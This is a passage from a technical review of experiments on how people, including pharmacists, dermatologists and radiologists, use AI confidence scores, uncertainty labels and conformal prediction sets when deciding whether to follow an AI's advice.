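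The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. Its confidence scores were roughly sensible in one condition, too high in another, too low in a third, and reversed in the fourth, where high confidence meant it was probably wrong. The table shows the share of trials in which participants judged the AI correctly.

| Confidence scores | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
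| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. The reversed scale was much harder. With it, 44% of participants were classed as non-learners, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. Non-learners were those who were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials.

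Li and Steyvers describe how people read the scores with a linear-in-log-odds formula. If $c$ is the confidence that the AI reports and $v$ is the probability that the person thinks it is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The intercept $b$ is baseline trust. If it is above zero, the person thinks the AI is more likely right than wrong when it reports 50%. The slope $w$ is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes every score at face value, someone with $w = 0$ ignores the scores, and someone with a negative $w$ trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

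At the start, the average participant had a $b$ of about 0.6 and a $w$ of about 0.7. A person with these values would read a reported 50% as a 65% chance that the AI is right, and a reported 90% as 89%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, $b$ had fallen to −1.9 and $w$ had risen to nearly 3. That person would now read a reported 50% as only 13%, but a reported 80% as nearly 90%.

The model also describes how people get from one reading to the other. Let $g$ be 1 if the AI turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. After each trial, both parameters move in proportion to the surprise, $g - v$:

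$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong. If the AI reports 90% and is wrong, both baseline trust and the slope fall. If it reports 50%, the logarithm is zero and the slope does not change, because that trial gives no information about whether high scores are better than low ones.

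With the reversed scale, the people who learned ended with an average slope of −2.15. The others ended at about zero, so they had stopped using the scores without learning to read them in reverse.

These results depend on the feedback participants got immediately after every trial about whether the AI had been right. A doctor who uses a skin classifier gets a definite answer mainly for the patches that go to biopsy. If the doctor leaves a patch alone because the screen shows "benign, 85%", they may not find out for years that this was a mistake. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

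The scores were also far more informative than most real ones. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the researchers' distributions imply an AUROC above 0.99, far higher than Yona and colleagues found for language models. With noisier scores, people would need more trials to detect the same bias. And because participants couldn't solve the dot task themselves, the experiment does not show how they would weigh a score against their own judgment.

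*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

### Effects on people's own confidence

To decide when to overrule an AI, people need to judge their own reliability, and the AI's confidence can distort that judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make three rounds of 40 income predictions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

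During the second round, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. Part of this shift persisted in the third round, when the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change. The shift occurred whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it while they watched. Half of the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and their confidence shifted less. For them, the difference between the first and third rounds was not significant.

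For most people this made calibration worse. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence took them further from their actual accuracy. Suppose someone who is right 64% of the time feels 70% sure before working with the AI and 76% sure afterwards. If they choose between their own answer and the AI's by picking the one with higher confidence, they will now reject an AI verdict with 74% confidence that they would have accepted before. Rejecting it is the wrong choice if the AI's scores are calibrated.

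The results fit this account. Among participants who received AI advice, those with worse calibration rejected correct advice more often and had lower final accuracy, though they also accepted wrong advice less often. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round, but not in later rounds. For the 25 overconfident people who were more confident than the AI, moving their confidence towards the AI's improved their calibration.

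The experiment had no group that did all three rounds without seeing the AI's confidence, so some of the shift may have come from practice. The links to rejected advice are also only correlations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a related effect from another experiment, in which people felt more confident in their decisions on cases where the AI's certainty was high than on cases where it was low, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

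### Saying where the uncertainty comes from

A display could also show whether uncertainty comes from chance (aleatoric) or from missing knowledge (epistemic). In principle this helps experts, who have more reason to overrule the AI when the uncertainty is epistemic.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels with 80 people who estimated house prices. Because prices are numbers rather than categories, the AI gave a range. Participants made a first estimate, then saw the range with a label that attributed the uncertainty either to the data or to the AI's limited knowledge, and could revise their estimate. A tutorial explained the label, and only people who passed a test on it took part.

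The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's estimate as a share of the distance from their first estimate. Someone who first says $400,000, sees a range centred on $500,000 and changes to $450,000 has a weight of 0.5. Among people whose first estimate lay outside the AI's range, the fitted weight fell from about 0.87 for the narrowest ranges to 0.57 for the widest when the uncertainty was labelled as coming from the data. Relying less on wide ranges was reasonable because the experiment placed their centres further from the true price. Changing the label made no significant difference, although reliance fell somewhat faster when the uncertainty was labelled as coming from missing knowledge (p = 0.08).

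Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, studied 240 people who predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty lowered reliance compared with showing none, but showing randomness in the data lowered it more than showing missing knowledge. This is the opposite of the trend in the house-price experiment and of what an expert should do. Participants without special knowledge of insurance had little reason to favour their own judgment in either case, so the result may not apply to experts. Participants also found the system slightly more useful when it showed its uncertainty, even though they relied on it less.

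These experiments give designers little reason to expect that the labels will help people decide when to rely on an AI. The labels are also hard to define. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* shows that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty contradict each other, so two systems could label the same uncertainty differently.

### What recurs and what depends on the task

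The most consistent effect is on reliance. People followed the AI less when its reported uncertainty about incomes, house prices and insurance costs was higher. With skin images, they did so when they saw counts. People's own confidence also shifted in two experiments with different designs, but this effect is less well established.

Effects on accuracy vary much more. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) is one of the more encouraging studies. Its first experiment, which was preregistered and had 445 participants, compared decisions on three datasets made with no AI, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction plus a visualization of its uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues report that uncertainty information significantly improved performance across the paper's three experiments.

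Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no such gain on two other tasks. They gave 100 people visual puzzles and 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, divided into groups of 20, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. On the puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option were right 60.5% of the time, not significantly more than those who saw only its answer. On the logic questions, people were right 47.0% of the time with the probabilities and 48.5% without them. Written explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5% on the logic questions but did not help on the puzzles.

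The puzzle probabilities contained information that people failed to use. After the experiment, the researchers applied a simple rule to the same answers. It accepted the AI's choice if its probability was far enough ahead of the second choice, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time. It caught fewer of the AI's errors than the participants did (31.2% against 37.5%), but it accepted 95.0% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 75.8% for participants.

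## A set of possible answers instead of one

A classifier can also express uncertainty by listing several labels instead of attaching a number to one. For a photograph of a dark patch of skin, it might return "benign mole or melanoma" when it is unsure and only "benign mole" when it is not. A prediction set is such a list, built to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of cases. Researchers call this rate the coverage.

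A simpler design always shows the classifier's three most probable labels. This gives people alternatives, but the list is just as long for an easy case as for a hard one. Prediction sets vary in length, so people can tell from a long list that the prediction is uncertain.

### How split conformal prediction builds a set

The usual method, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier that gives each label a probability. It needs a calibration set of labeled past cases that the classifier was not trained on. Suppose a hospital has 99 such cases and wants 90% coverage.

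1. For each past case, take the probability that the classifier gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. The result is a score that is high when the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new case, list every label whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

Suppose the classifier gives a new patient's patch a probability of 0.55 for benign mole, 0.25 for melanoma, and 0.12 and 0.08 for two other diagnoses. The set is "benign mole or melanoma". The set would have had one label if benign mole had received 0.90, and four if each diagnosis had received 0.25.

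In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The set for a case $x$ is

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - \hat{p}_y(x) \le \hat{q}\,\}.$$

This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which is exactly when the list includes the true label. Using the 89th smallest score as the cutoff would give only 89% coverage.

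This argument holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor classifier gives true labels low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Coverage alone does not indicate quality, because a set of every possible label always contains the right one. Researchers have also adapted the method beyond diagnosis, to produce sets of possible ranks for job candidates and to filter the claims in generated text.

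### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where the probability is an average over new cases that resemble the past ones. It does not apply to a particular patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives an example in which a 95% set containing diseases B and D "means that the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading. In the example above, if the classifier's probabilities happen to be correct, the true diagnosis is in the patient's set with a probability of 0.55 + 0.25 = 80%, not 90%. Other patients' sets make up the difference. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without making assumptions about how the data arise.

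The guarantee also does not hold for every subgroup. If coverage is 95% for the 80% of patients with lighter skin and 70% for the 20% with darker skin, the average is still 90%. Engineers can aim for 90% in each of several groups they choose in advance, but this takes more data. The same problem arises when a doctor treats some patients immediately and refers others, because errors may be concentrated in the first group. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* therefore proposes a limit on errors among the patients a doctor acts on and a separate coverage guarantee for the rest.

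The guarantee also fails if the population changes. The ranking argument assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera or a different mix of patients can break this assumption.

Finally, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital typically calibrates once and keeps the same threshold. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the effect of this on images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, while with 200 cases none did. With 10 cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and it covers less than 85% of new cases whenever all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the distribution. This has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about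 20%, which is close to the measured rate.

### Do sets help people who are free to ignore them?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized experiment with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each person got either no help, the model's three most probable labels, or a conformal set, with 50 people in each of the nine combinations of task and condition.

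The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list within each task and told participants the figure, which was 94%, 92% or 98% depending on the task. They did not show the probabilities of individual labels. The table gives the differences in average accuracy as Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, is in units of standard deviations.

| Task | Set vs no help | Set vs top three | Top three vs no help |
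|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Conformal sets beat both alternatives on all three tasks. This is stronger evidence than most results on confidence scores, because the researchers fixed the comparisons in advance and found the same ordering each time. But sets did not generally produce synergy. The model alone did better than people with sets on emotions (67.2% correct versus 59.1%) and on names. On objects, people with sets did better than the model, but so did people with no help.

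The sets could have outperformed the top three labels because they varied in length or simply because they were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 labels. Sets helped most when they contained only one label, which is just the model's answer, shown when the model is confident. A single answer with a confidence score might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test that display.

People without help were also less accurate on the cases where the model produced long sets. A long set therefore often marks a case that is hard for people as well as the model. Low confidence scores had the same problem in the 2020 income experiment. In a follow-up on emotions, accuracy was 56.9% with slightly longer sets (2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49), compared with 59.1% before, although chance could explain the difference.

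Participants picked a label from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, about as often as the stated coverage would suggest. These rates do not show whether they chose labels outside the set in the right cases. On some kinds of object that the model recognized poorly, people with sets tended to be less accurate than people working alone.

### Making people choose from the set

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, propose a stricter design in which the expert must pick a label from the set. They argue that ordinary advice helps only people who can tell when to follow it, and that experiments have not found a reliable way to teach this. An expert who must choose from the set does not need to make that judgment.

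The drawback is that the expert is certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the true label. Higher coverage makes this rarer, but it also makes the sets larger and the expert's choice harder. Straitouri and colleagues therefore look for the coverage level at which experts would be most accurate, rather than fixing it at 90% or 95%.

Choosing which set to show requires an estimate of how accurate an expert would be with each possible set. The estimate is based on how often experts confuse one label with another when working alone, and on the assumption that removing labels leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose that doctors who see a melanoma call it melanoma 60% of the time, a benign mole 25% of the time, and one of two other diagnoses 10% and 5% of the time. With the set "benign mole or melanoma", their predicted accuracy on melanomas is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25) = 71%. If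 the set instead pairs melanoma with the diagnosis they choose 10% of the time, it is 0.60 / 0.70 = 86%. A set helps more when it removes the label that experts most often confuse with the right one.

In simulations with real data, experts using the system made about 80% fewer errors than experts alone. But no real experts used the system, so this result depends on the assumption about how people choose.

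Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then tested the design on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions while sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories (*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, 2023). People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any label.

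People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive level of coverage. The lenient version lets them answer correctly when the set omits the true label, but it also lets them reject sets that contain it, and in this task the harm from wrong rejections seems to have outweighed the benefit. Except on very easy images, people were also more accurate with smaller sets, provided the true label was still included, which supports the idea behind shortening the list.

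These results come from one image task without domain experts, and a doctor may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history. Whether restricting people to the set helps also depends on how often it contains the true label and how well they choose from it. If sets contain the true label 95% of the time, people who are right 76% of the time alone must choose correctly from at least 80% of the sets that contain it to match their accuracy alone.

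The strict design makes some people wrong who would have been right alone, even when average accuracy rises. If the sets omit the true label in 5 of 100 cases, and the doctor would have got 3 of those 5 right without help, three patients are worse off, however many others benefit. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to limit how often this happens and found a trade-off between limiting it and raising accuracy. Their method relies on an assumption that no experiment can fully verify, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set.

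The 2022 paper accepts that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. This safeguard is sensible, but it means experts must still sometimes judge whether to trust the system, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

### Unfamiliar images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets on images unlike those used for calibration. Each of 600 participants labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had heavily corrupted the other twelve with blur, frost or snow. Participants saw either no advice, the classifier's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set built for 95% coverage. Everyone could search for labels that were not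 shown.

Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. But on easy corrupted images, people with sets were the least accurate of the three groups with advice (79.5%, against 89.6% with the top answer and 85.7% with the top ten). The classifier's top answer was right on all of these images, so the extra labels could only distract people.

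On hard ordinary images, people shown sets of labels did best when the sets were fairly short. When the sets averaged 8 labels, they were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for people shown the top ten labels and 55.6% for people shown the top answer, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped. When the sets averaged more than 50 labels, people using them were right only 52.8% of the time. When people shown sets gave a wrong answer on hard ordinary images, the right one was in the set about 60% of the time.

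The results for hard corrupted images were as follows.

| Average set length | No advice | Top answer | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets clearly beat the other kinds of advice here, but on the images with the longest sets, people did just as well with no advice. The main benefit in that row was avoiding the harm from the classifier's wrong answers. The classifier's top answer was right on only 1 of those 10 images, and its top ten answers included the true label on 2.

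The sets worked as well as they did because they still contained the true label for 90% of the hard corrupted images. The guarantee does not extend to such images, but the corruption made the classifier less sure, which lengthened the sets. If a new camera instead made a skin classifier confidently wrong, the sets would be short and often omit the right diagnosis, and a doctor would have no warning.

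### Tests with medical specialists

There is still little evidence from doctors. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 62 cardiologists interpreted recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group got a single suggested diagnosis, and the other got a set of possible diagnoses. Sets significantly improved accuracy, particularly on complex cases (d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67). Adding a written explanation relevant to the case improved accuracy further (d = 0.62).

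This is encouraging because the participants were specialists working on a problem from their own field. However, it was a Wizard-of-Oz study, meaning the researchers simulated the AI's advice. The result therefore shows that cardiologists can benefit from a list of diagnoses, but the study didn't test whether a working conformal system's lists would be good enough to help them.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets of possible labels produced by three conformal methods with the sets of labels that several experts had given to the same images of cervical cells. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class, but often included unlikely classes too. A doctor who had to rule out these extra possibilities might order unnecessary tests or stop taking the sets seriously.

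### What should a doctor do with a set?

Hullman and colleagues object that decision theory defines the best use of a calibrated probability but not of a prediction set. With a probability, a doctor can compare the risk of melanoma with the threshold at which a biopsy becomes the better choice. The set "benign mole or melanoma" does not show which is more likely. In the worked example, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15, so it would be the same whether the probability of melanoma was 16% or 80%. A doctor whose biopsy threshold is 20% should biopsy only the second patient. A doctor whose threshold is 10% should biopsy a patient whose probability of melanoma is 12%, but that patient's set would not include melanoma.

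People can fill this gap in different ways. Hullman and colleagues imagine three possible states, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set containing B and C. Someone who treats the listed options as equally likely gives each 50%. Someone who keeps the prior 2:1 ratio of B to C, and assumes a 95% chance that the answer is in this set, gives about 63% to B, 32% to C and 5% to A. Someone who has seen many such sets and their outcomes could use the actual frequencies, which may differ from both estimates. A doctor might also use the set only to check a diagnosis they already had in mind.

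One argument for sets is that they suit people who want protection against bad outcomes. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers a decision-maker who wants the best result that can be guaranteed with high probability, such as 90%. If this person has only a set that contains the true label with that probability, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome across the labels in the set is least bad. The paper also proves that suitably designed sets contain all the information such a person needs.

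Suppose a missed melanoma is three times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. If the set is "benign mole or melanoma", the worst possible harm is 1 with a biopsy and 3 without one, so a doctor guarding against the worst case should do the biopsy. But if the probability of melanoma is 16%, the expected harm is 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 with a biopsy and 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 without one, so a doctor trying to minimize average harm would not do it. Hullman and colleagues accept that caution may be reasonable in medicine, so worst-case reasoning suits some doctors but not all.

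Another approach is to build sets whose members have similar consequences for the decision. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this, using skin diagnoses as an example. If every condition in the set calls for the same treatment, the doctor doesn't need to know which one the patient has. This works only if designers know in advance how the doctor values the possible outcomes. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the theory to decisions that affect the outcome, as when a doctor chooses between two drugs and needs to know what would happen with each.

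Good probabilities are hard to get in practice when there are many labels, because the data needed to calibrate them fully grows exponentially with the number of labels. A conformal set needs far less data, though its guarantee is weaker. Hullman and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not make ideal use of a probability, even when theory defines the ideal.

Experiments are needed to show whether people decide better with sets than with calibrated probabilities. The image-labeling study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, because its classifier's probabilities were well calibrated on ordinary images. In that study, sets did no better than the top answer or the top ten on easy images, but short sets did somewhat better on hard ones. The study scored answers by whether they were correct and how close in meaning they were to the right label, not by how much harm a mistake would do.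 It therefore can't show which display would lead to better decisions when one mistake is worse than another, as a missed melanoma is worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

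## Confidence displays for clinicians and pharmacists

Most participants in the experiments on confidence scores were members of the public judging incomes, photographs or house prices. Clinicians and pharmacists know their subject, often have information the AI lacks, and are accountable for their mistakes, so they may use a confidence score differently. Few studies of professionals isolate the effect of the score, because most introduce it together with a heatmap, an explanation or the AI's verdict.

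### A histogram for checking pills

Before a prescription leaves a pharmacy, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the right pills. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI help with this task among 30 pharmacists in the United States. Participants compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the contents. Each did 100 checks with AI and 100 without.

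The AI was a neural network that identified the pills in the photograph. Fifteen pharmacists saw four checkboxes showing whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the reference. The other fifteen saw the checkboxes plus a histogram of predicted probabilities. The network made 50 predictions for each photograph to produce the histogram, with a random part of the network switched off each time. Closer agreement among the predictions indicates lower uncertainty. Both groups saw the same photographs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the histogram.

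The network normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. The researchers picked photographs on which it was right only 79% of the time, because participants would otherwise have seen hardly any errors. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision.

| AI's recommendation | Trials | No AI | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject wrong pills | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
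| Accept right pills | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Accept wrong pills | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject right pills | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(Without AI there is no recommendation, so that column has one figure for wrong pills and one for right pills.)

Overall, the histogram group was slightly less accurate than the group with only checkboxes. Lester and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the histogram protects patients when the AI advises accepting the wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases. The histogram group decided correctly in 25 of 30 (83.3%), compared with 23 of 30 (76.7%) for the checkbox group, and 30 decisions per group are far too few to support the conclusion.

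The 22 cases where the AI correctly recommended rejection are better evidence that the histogram helped pharmacists catch errors. Across all 24 bottles with the wrong pills, the histogram group missed 1.2 on average, the checkbox group 2.3, and pharmacists without AI 4.5. But the histogram group also rejected 5.7 of the 76 bottles with the right pills, compared with 3.5 in the checkbox group.

The histogram could have made pharmacists better at telling right pills from wrong ones, or just more cautious. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the two:

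$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong pills that people reject, $F$ is the share of right pills that they reject, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who rejects more of everything raises both $H$ and $F$, which leaves $d'$ about the same. In the pooled results, $d'$ is roughly 3.1 with the histogram, 3.0 with only checkboxes and 2.5 without AI. So the AI's advice made pharmacists better at telling wrong pills from right ones, while the histogram mostly made them more cautious. The histogram may also have helped them judge when to follow the AI's advice to reject a pill, since the histogram group followed that advice more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

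Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common wrong pills are. In the trial, 24% of the bottles contained them, far more than in a real pharmacy. Suppose 2% of 1,000 bottles contain the wrong pills and the AI judges every bottle correctly. At the rates in the first two rows of the table, adding the histogram would catch about one more error and lead to about 50 more needless rejections. An average American community pharmacy fills slightly more than 1,000 prescriptions a week. Lester and colleagues consider a needless double-check better than giving a patient the wrong drug, and they could be right even at 50 to 1, but that ratio is much higher than the one in the trial.

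The histogram group was also faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per check depending on the situation. When the AI wrongly recommended rejection, for example, the histogram group took 7.6 seconds and the checkbox group 9.3. This is surprising, since the histogram gave pharmacists more to look at. Differences in age and experience may partly explain it. The average age was about 36 in the histogram group and 43 in the checkbox group, and five people in the checkbox group had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one in the histogram group. With so few participants, a few unusually cautious pharmacists could also have produced much of the difference in rejections.

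Participants rated their trust in the AI after each check. In a companion paper, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Lester and colleagues report that the histogram raised trust overall, as they had hypothesized. Yet the histogram group relied less on the AI's recommendations to accept a bottle, rejecting more of those bottles.

### Confidence combined with explanations

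In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, diagnosed images as melanoma or harmless mole. They saw the same images in three rounds at least two weeks apart. Most worked without AI in the first round. In the second, everyone saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw an explanation. The explanation named the visual features the AI had detected, outlined them on the image, and described the evidence for each as strong or weak. "Strong" meant a calibrated probability above 0.7.

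In the third round, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 out of 10 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. This 0.13-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.039) but tiny. In the second round, when clinicians could not see how sure the AI was, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47. That gap was not significant, but it was only 0.06 points smaller. Some images are probably easier for both the AI and clinicians, which would produce a gap even without a confidence display.

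Clinicians' trust in the AI's diagnoses was almost the same whether its stated confidence was high (6.95) or low (6.96). The explanations did not improve diagnosis much either. Accuracy rose from 66.2% in the first round to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, then to 73.2% with the explanation, but the second gain could easily be due to chance. Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often after seeing the explanation. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this could also be due to chance.

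The wording may have been part of the problem, because it described the AI's confidence in each feature rather than in the diagnosis. A clinician who reads "strong evidence" of one feature still doesn't know how likely melanoma is.

Dermatologists in the 2020 study by Maron and colleagues did not become more confident with AI help. Chanda and colleagues also suggest that this was because the network displayed high confidence even when it was wrong. This doesn't fit the published figures, which show that its displayed confidence was low, on average, when it was wrong.

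Radiologists use the category BI-RADS 4 for suspicious findings on a mammogram that call for a biopsy. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to judge whether each of 200 such findings was benign or malignant. The radiologists first judged each image without the AI. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its classification and a percentage for its certainty. They could change their answer at each stage.

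The radiologists' average accuracy was 75.0% alone, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% with everything. The AI's own accuracy, calculated from its sensitivity and specificity, was about 73%, so the combination outperformed either alone. The final gain was statistically significant but amounts to five or six more correct images per radiologist.

All four radiologists said that the AI's certainty affected their trust in its verdict and their willingness to change their minds. They said a certainty of 70–80% with a plausible heatmap could persuade them. But Jungmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer the effect of the certainty display, because they tested it only in combination with the heatmap. The certainty display also appeared together with the verdict, which could have produced the gain by itself, and the percentages were not calibrated.

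### When doctors and the AI are unsure about different cases

Showing the AI's confidence did not raise accuracy in the 2020 income experiment, probably because people did worse than the AI even where it was unsure. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) found a medical task where doctors do better than the AI when it is unsure.

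Nine physicians examined chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a lung condition that kills about 40% of the people who develop it. There were 414 X-rays, though not every physician read them all. Physicians rated each X-ray from 1 (confident that the signs were absent) to 8 (confident that they were present). The researchers treated ratings of 4 or 5 as uncertain, along with the corresponding AI probabilities, 0.357 to 0.643. They assessed the accuracy of each physician and the AI by comparing their answers with the combined judgment of the other eight physicians.

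The AI was right on 84.7% of the X-rays and physicians on 80.8%. But on the 20.8% of X-rays where the AI was unsure, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. Physicians were unsure about only 5.6% of the X-rays, and on those the AI was right 79.4% of the time and physicians 62.6%. Both were unsure about only 1.7% of the X-rays.

If physicians read and decide only the fifth of X-rays where the AI is unsure, accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points on those X-rays, or 2 points overall. This strategy reached 86.9% accuracy in the study. If physicians instead read every X-ray and use the AI's answer when they are unsure, accuracy is 82.4%. This gain is smaller because physicians rarely feel unsure, even on many X-rays they get wrong.

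These figures show only the potential benefit of a display, because physicians read the X-rays without seeing the AI's output and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. The physicians' accuracy of 69.8% may change when they see an uncertain AI prediction next to the X-ray.

### How radiologists combine a probability with their own judgment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how seeing such predictions affects doctors' judgments. In the experiment, first published as a working paper in 2023, 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had certain chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers scored the answers against the averaged judgment of five chest specialists.

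The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists moved their estimates towards its probabilities, but on average their estimates did not improve. Access to clinical history brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' judgment.

The average combines opposite effects. Radiologists were more accurate with the AI when it gave a probability near zero, meaning it was confident that a condition was absent. They were less accurate with it when the probability was in the middle range, although this signal of uncertainty should have left their accuracy roughly unchanged.

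Someone who follows Bayes' rule could not be worse off on average with the extra information. To find out where radiologists departed from the rule, Agarwal and colleagues used the following model. Let $q$ be the radiologist's probability of disease before seeing the AI's output $s$, and $p$ the probability afterwards. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{disease})}{P(s \mid \text{no disease})} + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

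The fraction after $b$ is the likelihood ratio, or how much more often the AI gives this output for patients with the disease than for patients without it. Bayes' rule requires $b = d = 1$. It also requires a likelihood ratio calculated among patients who look the same to the radiologist, because the radiologist has already accounted for what is visible on the X-ray.

Radiologists broke the rule in two ways. They gave the AI's information far too little weight, with an estimated $b = 0.26$ compared with $d = 0.88$ for their own information. They also behaved as if the AI's output were independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

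Underweighting the AI cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who makes only this mistake still moves toward the right answer, just not far enough. Treating the AI's output as independent evidence is worse, because it can move the radiologist away from the right answer.

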